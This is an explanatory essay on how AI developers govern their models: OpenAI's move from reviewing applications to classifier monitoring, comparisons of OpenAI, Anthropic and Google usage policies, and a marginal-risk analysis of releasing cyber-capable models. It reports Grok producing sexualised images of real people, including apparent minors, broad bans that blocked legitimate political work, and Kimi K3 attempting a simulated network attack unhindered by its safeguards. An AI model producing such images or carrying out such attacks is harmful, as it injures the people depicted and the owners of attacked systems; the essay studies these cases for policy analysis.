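On 25 October 2022 OpenAI introduced a policy that its changelog describes as "outcomes-based". Builders still had to submit their applications, but could launch them immediately if they complied with OpenAI's policies. The paperwork was also shorter. The App Registration form asked for a description of about two sentences, a link to one short video, and confirmation that the product complied and was sending end-user IDs, codes that let OpenAI identify which of an application's users made a request.

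Two weeks later, on 9 November, OpenAI dropped registration altogether and said it would look for violations using automated and manual methods. At the end of that month it released ChatGPT, its own open-ended chatbot, which would have made it awkward to keep requiring customers' chatbots to stick to one subject.

By March 2023 monitoring had replaced the review. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used classifiers, separate models or sets of rules that flag content likely to break its policies. Staff checked that the classifiers were working and studied unusual traffic for new kinds of abuse. Users who repeatedly sent prohibited requests got a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban. In November 2023 OpenAI added a way to appeal against a suspension, according to Bai's *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts* (2023).

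OpenAI merged its rules on applications and on content in February 2023, and in October 2025 it adopted one set of policies for all its products. Most of the old constraints are now only recommendations. OpenAI still advises human review, logins, narrow inputs and short outputs, but a builder can launch without them.

### Approval in advance against monitoring afterwards

A reviewer learns what a product is for, who will use it and which safeguards it has, and can ask for changes before anyone gets hurt. Staff who monitor traffic see what people type, including things the builder never thought of.

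If OpenAI usually kept to its two days, the wait was a small burden on app builders compared with the uncertainty. One builder complained in the thread on chatbots that new rules had barred a product halfway through its development. Others could not tell whether a borderline use was likely to pass or had almost no chance, and asked OpenAI to publish examples of successful requests.

Some also thought the rules were unfair. In the thread on content completers, a participant pointed out that an established company's product generated whole paragraphs while newcomers had to stop at 30 tokens. OpenAI replied that some applications had older approvals, some belonged to selected partners who were helping it develop the guidelines, and some features ran on other companies' models. The partnerships were useful because OpenAI could not have learned that length caps did little without letting a few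 customers exceed them. But newcomers could not tell whether a rival's exception came from better safeguards or an earlier start.

Reviewer capacity was a harder limit. By November 2021, tens of thousands of app builders were using the API. If 30,000 had access and one in ten submitted a single product each year, OpenAI would have had 3,000 reviews a year, or about 12 every working day, not counting resubmissions. That is several times the recent yearly load of Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team. At that rate, OpenAI could have kept up only by reviewing each application briefly, and brief reviews are least useful for open-ended products, which worried it most.

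The review also depended on builders coming forward and keeping their products as described. During the pandemic, the game designer Jason Rohrer used GPT-3 to build a friendly chatbot, Samantha, and let other people make their own versions through a service named Project December. One man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. According to NDTV, OpenAI learned about the project and told Rohrer to dilute it or shut it down. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge lists three conditions: Rohrer had to bar users from building custom chatbots, add a filter for sensitive topics, and add a tool to monitor what users did. OpenAI looked for similar constraints when it reviewed applications, but here it was imposing them on a product people were already using. Rohrer refused to add the monitoring and lost access to GPT-3.

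A company that approves applications in advance still needs to monitor them. Shevlane makes this point about the mathematics chatbot, whose builder could loosen the template after approval. The API provider can see the prompts and could, in theory, notice the change.

Monitoring alone has a serious weakness because it begins after people have started using the product. Latitude, the company behind the text adventure game AI Dungeon, got early access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, and OpenAI promoted the game as an example of what the technology could do. In April 2021, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI began using a new monitoring system and found that the game was writing sexual stories about children in response to what certain players typed. A reviewer who asked how open-ended the game was would have had good reason to worry, but probably couldn't have predicted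 this.

The clean-up also caused harm. Automated filters banned some players by mistake, and Latitude explains in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it had to have people read players' stories to comply with OpenAI's policy. Players saw this as an invasion of privacy, and Latitude stopped in August 2021. It also acknowledged that many players were not to blame for the offending text, because the data used to fine-tune the game's model contained unsafe material. Earlier, in May, about 100 excerpts from players' stories had appeared on the message board 4chan. According to AI Dungeon's guidebook, they were leaked by a contractor labelling data for OpenAI's effort to detect offending text, and OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge.

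*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) points out that a company can ban rule-breakers only if it monitors their use in detail, and that the extent of this monitoring is unclear. OpenAI has since published part of its procedure for GPT-5 in *Safety checks*. The company sorts requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk ones gets errors and a warning email. If it continues for seven days, it usually loses access to the model. Builders can choose to send an identifier for each user, which makes it easier for OpenAI to block one person instead of the whole organisation.

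For most applications, OpenAI's move to monitoring seems reasonable. There were too many products to study closely, and the worst surprises came from what users typed, which reviewers could not learn from an application form. Approval in advance makes more sense when there are few applicants, a single mistake would be serious, or the company cannot see who is using its model.

### Approval returns for some uses

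OpenAI brought back approval for roughly this kind of case in its policy that took effect on 20 November 2026. It may now grant a partner an exception to some of its prohibitions after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. The exception covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. National security and law enforcement work also needs approval.

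The other group that needs approval is intermediaries, businesses that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, such as model routers, which pass each request to one of several companies' models. To OpenAI, a router's traffic may look like it comes from one enormous customer with many different purposes. If OpenAI cut the router off, it would also cut off the people who had done nothing wrong. According to a Chinese report carried by the financial site Eastmoney in October 2026, approved intermediaries must match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement with it. OpenAI is in effect asking them to do the monitoring that it cannot do itself.

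Some businesses that distribute OpenAI's models already pass rules of this sort on to their customers. The data company Databricks classes chat applications as high-risk. Its *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements* requires customers to keep these applications "grounded or topical", so that users cannot ask the model anything they like and get an unrestricted answer. Customers must also authenticate users outside their own organisation or log their activity. Databricks therefore still treats open-endedness as a risk, four years after OpenAI stopped reviewing applications for it.

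A company does not need approval merely because it builds a model into its own product, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) notes. The internet provider could launch its help-desk bot today without asking OpenAI, and so could the company with the post generator. OpenAI still prohibits spam, deceit and political campaigning, but it would have to catch people using the post generator for those purposes.

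## Application areas that developers restrict, and their reasons

Most app builders can now launch without the model developer's approval, so they rely on the usage policy to learn what the developer will not support. OpenAI's 2021 guidelines were largely about a product's design, such as how much text it could write. The policies in force in late 2026 are mostly about a product's purpose, such as reading employees' emotions or deciding who gets a loan.

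Developers' reasons for these restrictions fall into five main types. The type of reason determines what would have to change before a developer could drop the restriction.

- *Unreliable.* The tool makes too many mistakes. A better model may fix this.
- *Unfair.* The tool may treat some groups worse than others. A model that is more accurate on average may still do so, and the developer needs evidence about each group.
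- *No consent.* The use takes someone's face, voice or data without permission. A developer can allow it if it can check that the person agreed.
- *Easily misused.* Honest and dishonest customers want the same output. The developer has to find out more about the customer or limit what the tool can produce.
- *Illegal.* The developer has little choice unless the law changes.

According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026. OpenAI's current policy took effect eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years old and much shorter.

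| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading emotions | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Bans it everywhere, with the same exceptions | Does not mention it |
| Identifying people | Bans real-time identification in public spaces, and face databases without consent | Bans facial recognition that targets or tracks people without consent | Bans using biometrics without legally required consent |
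| Decisions on credit, jobs, housing and insurance | Requires human review | Requires review by a qualified person, and disclosure | Requires human supervision if a decision could materially harm someone's rights |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | Requires a licensed professional's involvement in tools that give tailored advice | Requires review by a qualified person, and disclosure | Bans deceptive claims of expertise |
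| Voice and likeness | Bans use without consent that could confuse people about what is authentic | Bans impersonation that misleads people | Bans undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive |
| Election campaigning | Bans it | Bans deceptive or disruptive methods | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes |
| Minors | Bans sexual exploitation and lists other harms to teenagers | Bans sexual exploitation and sets extra rules for products that serve minors | Bans sexual exploitation |
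| Sexual content for adults | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content | Bans all explicit content | Bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification |

### Identifying people and reading emotions

Google's cloud service for reading emotions classified photos of people as showing joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. In 2020 the company's Advanced Technology Review Council held back new emotion-reading services. Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation team, told Reuters that people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings, so software that inferred emotions could be insensitive. Google Cloud's Iced Tea committee then blocked 13 planned additions to the list of emotions, including embarrassment and contentment.

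Gennai's explanation is that inferring emotions from faces is both unreliable and unfair. Even a perfectly measured frown does not establish that the person is angry, and the mistakes would probably fall most heavily on people from cultures the designers knew least about. Google was considering a replacement that would describe movements such as frowning and smiling without interpreting them. This would have withheld only the doubtful inference from movement to feeling, although a customer could still make that inference by treating every frown as anger.

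The European Union has since prohibited AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the technology consultancy INNOQ). *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the examples of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, and a system that monitors whether students are paying attention. The customer that Google Cloud turned down wanted to detect stress in callers rather than staff. The Act's workplace ban would probably not cover that, so Google's committee was stricter than the later law.

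OpenAI's rule on emotions has almost the same scope as the Act's, while Anthropic's covers every setting. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) allowed no exceptions, but the company has since added the Act's two, for medicine and safety. A shop therefore cannot use Anthropic's Claude models to judge whether its customers look pleased, at least without their agreement. OpenAI's rule on emotions would not stop the shop, though its separate ban on classifying people by their biometric data might. Google's policy does not mention the subject, but its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) names "affective technology", meaning technology that deals with emotion, among the areas that got particular attention in the company's internal reviews of generative AI projects.

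OpenAI restricts biometric identification more than the EU AI Act does. The Act prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions. This technology recognises people from a distance as they pass, for instance by their faces. Police may use it when strictly necessary to search for an abducted person. *Article 5 prohibited AI practices*, an online copy of the law, also lists preventing a terrorist attack and finding a suspect in certain serious crimes as permitted purposes. OpenAI bans the practice in public spaces for everyone, including stadium owners and shopping centres. Even where the Act allows police to use the technology, they would need OpenAI's special permission to use its models for it.

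Anthropic and the Act both restrict the use of biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. Anthropic already had this list in June 2024, and probably took it from the law. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of a social media platform that guesses users' sexual orientation from their photos to show them advertisements. Under Anthropic's rule, a better model would not make this acceptable, but the users' consent might, because Anthropic exempts analysis that people have agreed to.

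IBM took the most drastic course by discontinuing its face-recognition service. It announced the decision six months after its ethics board refused to customise face recognition for a client during the pandemic.

### Decisions about credit, jobs, housing and insurance

Google Cloud refused credit-scoring work outright in 2020. Developers now usually allow AI to help with such decisions if a person reviews the result. OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in twelve areas, including credit, housing, employment, insurance, education and migration.

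Anthropic has repeatedly revised its rules for high-risk uses. It first set apart a group of "high-risk use cases" when it renamed its rules the Usage Policy (*Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*). From June 2024, customers had to disclose that they were using AI and have a qualified professional check advice or decisions about individuals before sending them out. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) specified that these requirements covered output that reached consumers, not dealings between businesses. This left unclear whether employers had to comply when screening their own job applicants. The November 2026 policy settles the question by listing hiring, promotion, pay and discipline and applying the rules to anyone who uses Anthropic's models for them.

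The reviewer must now have the training or experience to evaluate the output, and the authority to change it. The review must happen before anyone acts on the recommendation, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual, such as paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered or granting a public benefit. The waiver does not cover loan approvals, perhaps because a loan can harm a borrower who cannot repay it.

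A letting agent with 60 applications for one flat might ask a model to rank them and then read only the top five. This would probably break Anthropic's rule, which treats ranking as a high-risk recommendation, because the agent would reject the other 55 without anyone having checked them. Reading all 60 at three minutes each would take three hours. That may be most of the time the agent hoped to save, and it gives customers a reason to treat the review as a formality.

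Human review is also better at catching a model's mistakes than its bias. An attentive reviewer can notice that the model has misread a payslip, but discrimination often appears only across many decisions, so someone who sees one file at a time may miss it. Google Cloud's committee refused credit scoring because of this sort of bias. Anthropic's policy bans discriminatory practices, but neither it nor OpenAI's or Google's policy requires customers to compare results for different groups. The waiver for favourable decisions could add to the discrimination. If a model approved one group's insurance claims and sent another group's to a human reviewer, the second group would wait longer for the same money.

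The AI Act has its own rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit scoring. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). For now, a European lender may find more detailed instructions about human review in its supplier's usage policy than in the parts of the Act that already apply.

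### Medical, legal and financial advice

When a model only gives advice, a person can act on it without approval from an official or manager. OpenAI prohibits customers from building or offering tools that give others tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Customers also may not suggest that the AI holds professional credentials. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review such advice before it reaches someone who might rely on it. Its examples include diagnosing a condition, changing the dose of a medicine, recommending a particular investment and preparing a tax return.

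The stated concern is that mistakes can damage someone's health, finances or legal position. Anthropic wants a qualified person to remain accountable for what the customer delivers. The concern is partly about reliability, and better models could reduce that part. But even a very accurate model cannot lose its licence or pay compensation, so accountability would still be a reason for the restriction.

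Neither company restricts general information. A pharmacy's chatbot built on Claude may explain how a blood-pressure drug works, but it may not tell a particular customer to halve the dose unless a qualified person has checked the answer. Anthropic also allows a model to help people understand a diagnosis that a professional has already given. The written rule is clear, but a conversation can easily move from general information to individual advice. A customer who starts with a general question might mention a kidney condition two messages later and ask whether the usual dose is still safe. The pharmacy has to build a chatbot that detects the change.

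The rules most restrict organisations that use the model to serve the public. OpenAI's wording covers people who build or offer tools for others, so it does not stop someone from asking ChatGPT about their own eviction notice. A tenants' charity that used the same model in a free advice service, however, would need to involve a lawyer before the service could tell a tenant what to do. The difference is defensible because people may trust a charity's tool more than a general chatbot, but the charity's tool could well be safer if the charity had supplied it with checked material on local housing law.

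Google's policy is much looser. It prohibits misleading claims of expertise in areas such as health, finance and law if the purpose is to deceive. A builder who honestly described a tool as an unlicensed AI adviser would not break that rule.

### Cloned voices

Microsoft restricts the use of Custom Neural Voice, its software for reproducing a person's voice from a short sample. The company's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, told Reuters that Microsoft had to weigh restoring the speech of people with impairments against enabling political deepfakes. Microsoft released the product in full in February 2021, after more than two years of internal debate. The main conditions are that Microsoft verifies the speaker's consent and that employees trained in company policy approve each purchase.

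OpenAI faced the same choice with Voice Engine, a model it first developed in late 2022 that can imitate a speaker from a single 15-second sample. At first, OpenAI used it only with voices the company had chosen. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the company hired professional actors for ChatGPT's voice mode in September 2023 and for six preset voices that it offered through the API that November. App builders could have any text read aloud, but only in those preset voices.

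Late in 2023 OpenAI began private tests of a custom-voice model with a few partners. One of them, a health system affiliated with Brown University's medical school, used audio from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour. OpenAI described these results in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) and announced that it would not yet release the model widely. It cited the potential for misuse and noted that the risks were especially prominent in an election year. The partners had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their own users create voices.

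OpenAI has since relaxed this in stages. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices, but only for eligible customers. That limit remains for voices made from recordings. According to OpenAI's current instructions, the speaker must also read a set sentence of consent, and the sample must come from the same person. This check should stop a fraudster who has only a video clip of the victim, but it might not stop one who fakes the sentence with another company's software, which is a reason to restrict the customers as well.

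Any OpenAI API customer can now create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with a mid-range pitch. OpenAI does not ask for consent because there is no recording and no particular speaker. It tells customers not to request imitations of named people and does not allow children's voices. Someone could still describe a famous voice closely without naming its owner. In 2024 OpenAI argued that any broad release of synthetic voices should include a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent figures, but its current instructions do not mention one.

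Since July 2026, OpenAI has also made its synthetic speech easier to trace by adding SynthID, a hidden watermark that software can detect, to supported audio from its GPT-Live voice models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The watermark can help a newspaper or a court establish where a recording came from, but it does not prevent deepfakes or protect a victim on the phone who has no reason to check.

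### Sexualised images of real people

In its 2023 reviews, Google considered whether to offer photorealistic images of people. It weighed the danger of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefit to small businesses and creators, who could make good pictures cheaply. It decided to offer them, subject to strict testing and to guardrails such as filters and safety classifiers.

Elon Musk's company xAI was much more permissive with Grok, the chatbot built into his social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics analyzed more than 20,000 Grok images. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", mostly women, and 2% of the people appeared to be minors. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break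 Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the total number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing research by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

xAI's first response was to limit image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The aim was to deter anonymous abuse. But the change affected who could make the images and not what Grok would make, so a subscriber could carry on. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and the British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on the Monday.

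On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users, including subscribers. X also blocked users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in countries where such images are illegal. Elsewhere, it still let users generate them without the consent of the person shown.

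The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that the editing restriction was not yet working. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found Grok still hosted explicit AI-generated material.

Vergnolle, who has studied the case under the EU's Digital Services Act, argues that the safeguards were inadequate from the start. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported in the press, while Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, by an outside estimate. The law requires X to assess the risks of its services annually, but none of X's three reports covered Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

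Edits that remove clothing from a photo of a person were an easier case than most, because the harm is in the output itself. The developer can see that a user has uploaded such a photo and asked for less clothing, and doesn't need to know why. With text, a developer usually has to guess at the customer's purpose, because the same passage might be used in an advertisement or a fraud.

The Grok scandal helped produce an EU ban on "nudifier" apps. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, notes that the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban. The Council of the EU and the European Parliament each added one. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* traces lawmakers' pressure for the ban to the Grok controversy. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission,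 *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The ban described in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material. It also covers AI that generates realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A developer breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce such material, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. Large companies can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

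The second condition matters for general-purpose models because a developer can no longer defend itself by saying that it built the system for something else. It has to consider likely misuse before release, which is close to what Google asked of its own staff in the first factor it set out in 2018. However, the ban may not cover everything that happened in January. As worded, it could exclude an edit that puts a stranger in a bikini if no intimate parts are visible.

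Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another ban when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X, whose case was still open in early December. That doubt is fair about X, but the duty X neglected applies to very large platforms, and the new ban also covers a small developer that sells an undressing app and has no social network.

### Minors, companion chatbots and adult sexual content

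All three developers prohibit sexual content involving children, whatever the customer's purpose. Anthropic extends the ban to fiction and roleplay. OpenAI and Anthropic report abuse they detect to outside authorities. Legal, ethical and commercial reasons all favor the ban, since the material is generally illegal, children cannot consent, and no legitimate business needs a chatbot to produce it.

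OpenAI also lists non-sexual harms to teenagers. Customers may not use its models to promote unhealthy dieting to minors, shame them for their appearance, or encourage dangerous challenges. OpenAI clarified these protections in the October 2026 revision. Anthropic refers businesses that serve minors to a separate set of guidelines. Such rules work only if somebody knows the user's age, and a company that offers a model through an API often has to rely on its customers to determine it.

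Developers disagree most about sexual content for adults. Anthropic bans erotic chats and any depiction of sex acts. Google bans material made for pornography or sexual gratification, but may make exceptions for educational or artistic work. OpenAI has no general ban, but its policy prohibits sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and any sexual content involving minors. Anthropic's policy gives no specific reason for its broader ban. Fiction about invented adults is legal in many countries and involves no real person who could refuse consent, so the ban may have more to do with the kind of business Anthropic wants to run.

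None of the three policies prohibits companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, although in 2021 OpenAI ruled out flirtatious bots and set a very high standard for friendly ones. A builder can sell a companion that runs on Claude as long as it avoids erotic conversation and tells users they are talking to an AI, either at the start of every session or in the product's interface. Anthropic prohibits manipulative techniques that impair people's decisions, and OpenAI prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

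Those last two rules are hard to apply to a companion chatbot. A lonely user might come to depend on one over several months without either of them writing a message that breaks a rule. A developer that checks individual requests would see only affectionate small talk. Someone who reviewed the product before launch could at least ask how the builder makes money and whether the chatbot discourages users from leaving.

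### Election campaigning and the complaint about broad bans

OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying, along with election interference and attempts to discourage people from voting. In 2024, Anthropic similarly barred customers from using its models to promote a candidate, a party or a position on an issue, or to influence officials on legislation. Anthropic later said it was responding to the unknown risks that AI-generated content posed to democratic processes. The ban did not depend on any finding that campaigners were misusing its models.

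Users complained that Anthropic's blanket ban also obstructed policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic agreed in August 2025, and from 15 September it banned political uses only if they were deceptive or disruptive, or involved targeting voters. It did not publish figures on how much legitimate work the old rule had blocked, so it is unclear whether many users complained or only a few.

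The elections section of Anthropic's November 2026 policy no longer names voter targeting, though other sections still restrict some profiling. It now describes deceptive conduct at length: fake endorsements, automated calls that hide their artificial origin, networks of supposedly independent websites, and attempts to plant misleading material where search engines and AI systems will find it.

The companies' rules on political campaigning have diverged. OpenAI's policy forbids campaigning, which includes helping a town council candidate write an honest leaflet arguing for a new bus route. Anthropic would have refused the candidate in 2024 but now permits the leaflet if its claims are true. Google's policy does not mention campaigning and prohibits only deceptive claims about government or democratic processes.

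OpenAI's rule is easier to enforce, because a classifier can usually recognise a request for a campaign leaflet but often cannot tell whether the council cancelled the old bus service. Anthropic's rule targets the harm more closely, since helping a candidate write honest prose does not hurt voters. But it leaves more lies undetected, because spotting them requires knowing the facts. A ban on the whole subject makes most sense when a developer has little experience of how people will misuse its models, as Anthropic said was true of itself when it wrote its earlier rule.

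Developers have responded to the same complaint in other areas by adding exceptions. In December 2024, Google announced in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that its rewritten policy allows some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses that would otherwise break the rules. The policy also lets Google make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. A historian who needs a model to translate hateful propaganda might therefore qualify, but Google does not explain in the policy how to apply, and the historian may get no response beyond a refusal from its filters.

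Anthropic has responded by defining the restricted activity more precisely. It now tells customers that its prohibitions do not exclude any industry as such, and it lists work that its high-risk rules do not cover, including internal research, drafts and summaries. A law firm can have Claude summarise a client's documents without following these rules, which apply once the firm uses the model to advise the client.

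## Whether the same capability is available elsewhere

The second of Google's 2018 factors, nature and uniqueness, covers whether people can get the same capability elsewhere. For example, a council candidate can ask Claude for help with a campaign leaflet if OpenAI refuses, so OpenAI's ban on campaigning probably prevents few leaflets.

The question becomes more exact in terms of marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what would have happened without it:

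*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

Suppose a writing tool would help fraudsters cheat 1,000 people a year. If they would cheat 900 people with other tools anyway, the marginal risk is 100 victims a year. The developer may have other reasons for not wanting a part in 1,000 frauds, but withholding the tool would spare only 100 people.

### Estimating marginal risk

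A developer has to estimate both terms before it releases anything. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, broke the estimate into six steps, which they adapted from computer security:

1. *Identify the threat.* Name the misuse, the people likely to attempt it and the resources they have.
2. *Describe the existing risk.* How much of this harm happens already?
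3. *Describe the existing defences.* For phishing, these include spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* What could people do with the model that they couldn't do before, and would the existing defences stop it?
5. *Consider new defences.* How easily could defenders adapt, perhaps with the help of the same model?
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.*

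They wrote the steps for open-weight models, but a developer can also use them for a hosted model. In the fourth step, the developer can compare an open-weight release with no release or with offering the same model through an API. They warn against assuming that the API is safe, because people can get around its safeguards too.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against the steps and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that those six did not show an increase in risk, though not that the studies were wrong. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of nonconsensual sexual images to be considerable, because people with no special skill could use an open image model fine-tuned to depict a particular person. They judged the marginal risk of software that finds security flaws automatically to be low. Attackers and defenders had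 both used such software for years, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open-weight models.

The second judgement, from February 2024, depends on their stated assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools. A developer removes that advantage if it releases its most capable model to everyone on the same day.

The framework covers only part of a release decision. It has no way to weigh benefits against risks or account for harms nobody has thought of, and it leaves out the downsides of withholding a model.

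### A worked example with 1,000 software flaws

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The developer has given it to trusted defenders, who fix 150 flaws a month, and expects another company to offer the public a comparable model in four months. If the developer releases its model today, attackers can start looking for all 1,000 flaws. If it waits four months, defenders can fix 600 first, leaving 400.

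Anthropic said it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that defenders could begin securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

Comparing 1,000 flaws with 400 understates the value of waiting, because defenders keep fixing flaws after the release in both cases. A better measure is the flaw-month, one flaw exposed to attackers for one month. If attackers start with *N* open flaws and defenders fix *r* a month, the total exposure is *N*²/(2*r*). At 150 fixes a month, releasing today gives 1,000²/300, or about 3,333 flaw-months, and waiting gives 400²/300, or about 533. The marginal risk of releasing today is therefore about 2,800 flaw-months, or 84% of the exposure that would follow a release today.

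The result depends heavily on the delay and the repair rate. This table shows how many flaws are still open when the comparable model arrives:

| Comparable public model arrives in | 50 repairs a month | 150 repairs a month | 250 repairs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 975 | 925 | 875 |
| Two months | 900 | 700 | 500 |
| Four months | 800 | 400 | 0 |
| Seven months | 650 | 0 | 0 |

Delaying release does little good if defenders are slow to fix flaws. If the developer kept the model to itself and nobody fixed anything, attackers would start four months later with the same 1,000 flaws to exploit. A two-week delay would achieve little at any of these rates.

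The example leaves out that attackers may already be able to find some of the flaws with public models. If they can find 300 of the 1,000, those are at risk whether or not the developer releases the new model, and releasing it exposes only the other 700.

A security fix protects people only once they have installed it, and publishing it can reveal the flaw to attackers. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the research group used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The model succeeded for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. A developer should therefore count a flaw as fixed only when users have the update, which may be weeks after it is written.

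### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

The realistic length of the delay in the example depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures this by giving both kinds of model the same hacking tasks and looking for the earlier closed model that each open-weight model matches. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

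The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from attacks on simulated computer networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

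Other measurements vary more:

- CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, four months older. It matched the model's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.
- CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the best American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.
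- In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months on its general index since the start of the year.
- In October Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on hacking alone.

The groups use different tests and compare different models, so it is hard to say whether the gap is closing. Their disagreement matters for a release decision because defenders in the worked example, who repair 150 flaws a month, have 400 left if the lag is four months and none if it is seven.

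A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much ability is missing. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in ability since it began testing. It cautioned that its July results do not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. It did worse than the leading models on two tests of hacking ability. The first used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the second, a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

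But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so their conclusion does not extend to well-protected networks. A developer that asked only whether Kimi K3 matched the best models would miss the danger to small businesses with poor security.

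Price also affects the comparison. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost $0.28 per task at the advertised price. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which may make up for some of the difference in capability.

### Attempts to reproduce Mythos Preview's findings

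When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described several software flaws that the model had found and that programmers had since repaired. Others could therefore check whether public models would find the same flaws. If those models found them easily, Anthropic was withholding a capability that attackers already had.

Two of these flaws appeared in most of the tests. One is a fairly simple flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, which copies data into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits. The other had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. To understand it, a model has to follow a list of network data through several steps and notice that a comparison gives the wrong result for certain very large numbers.

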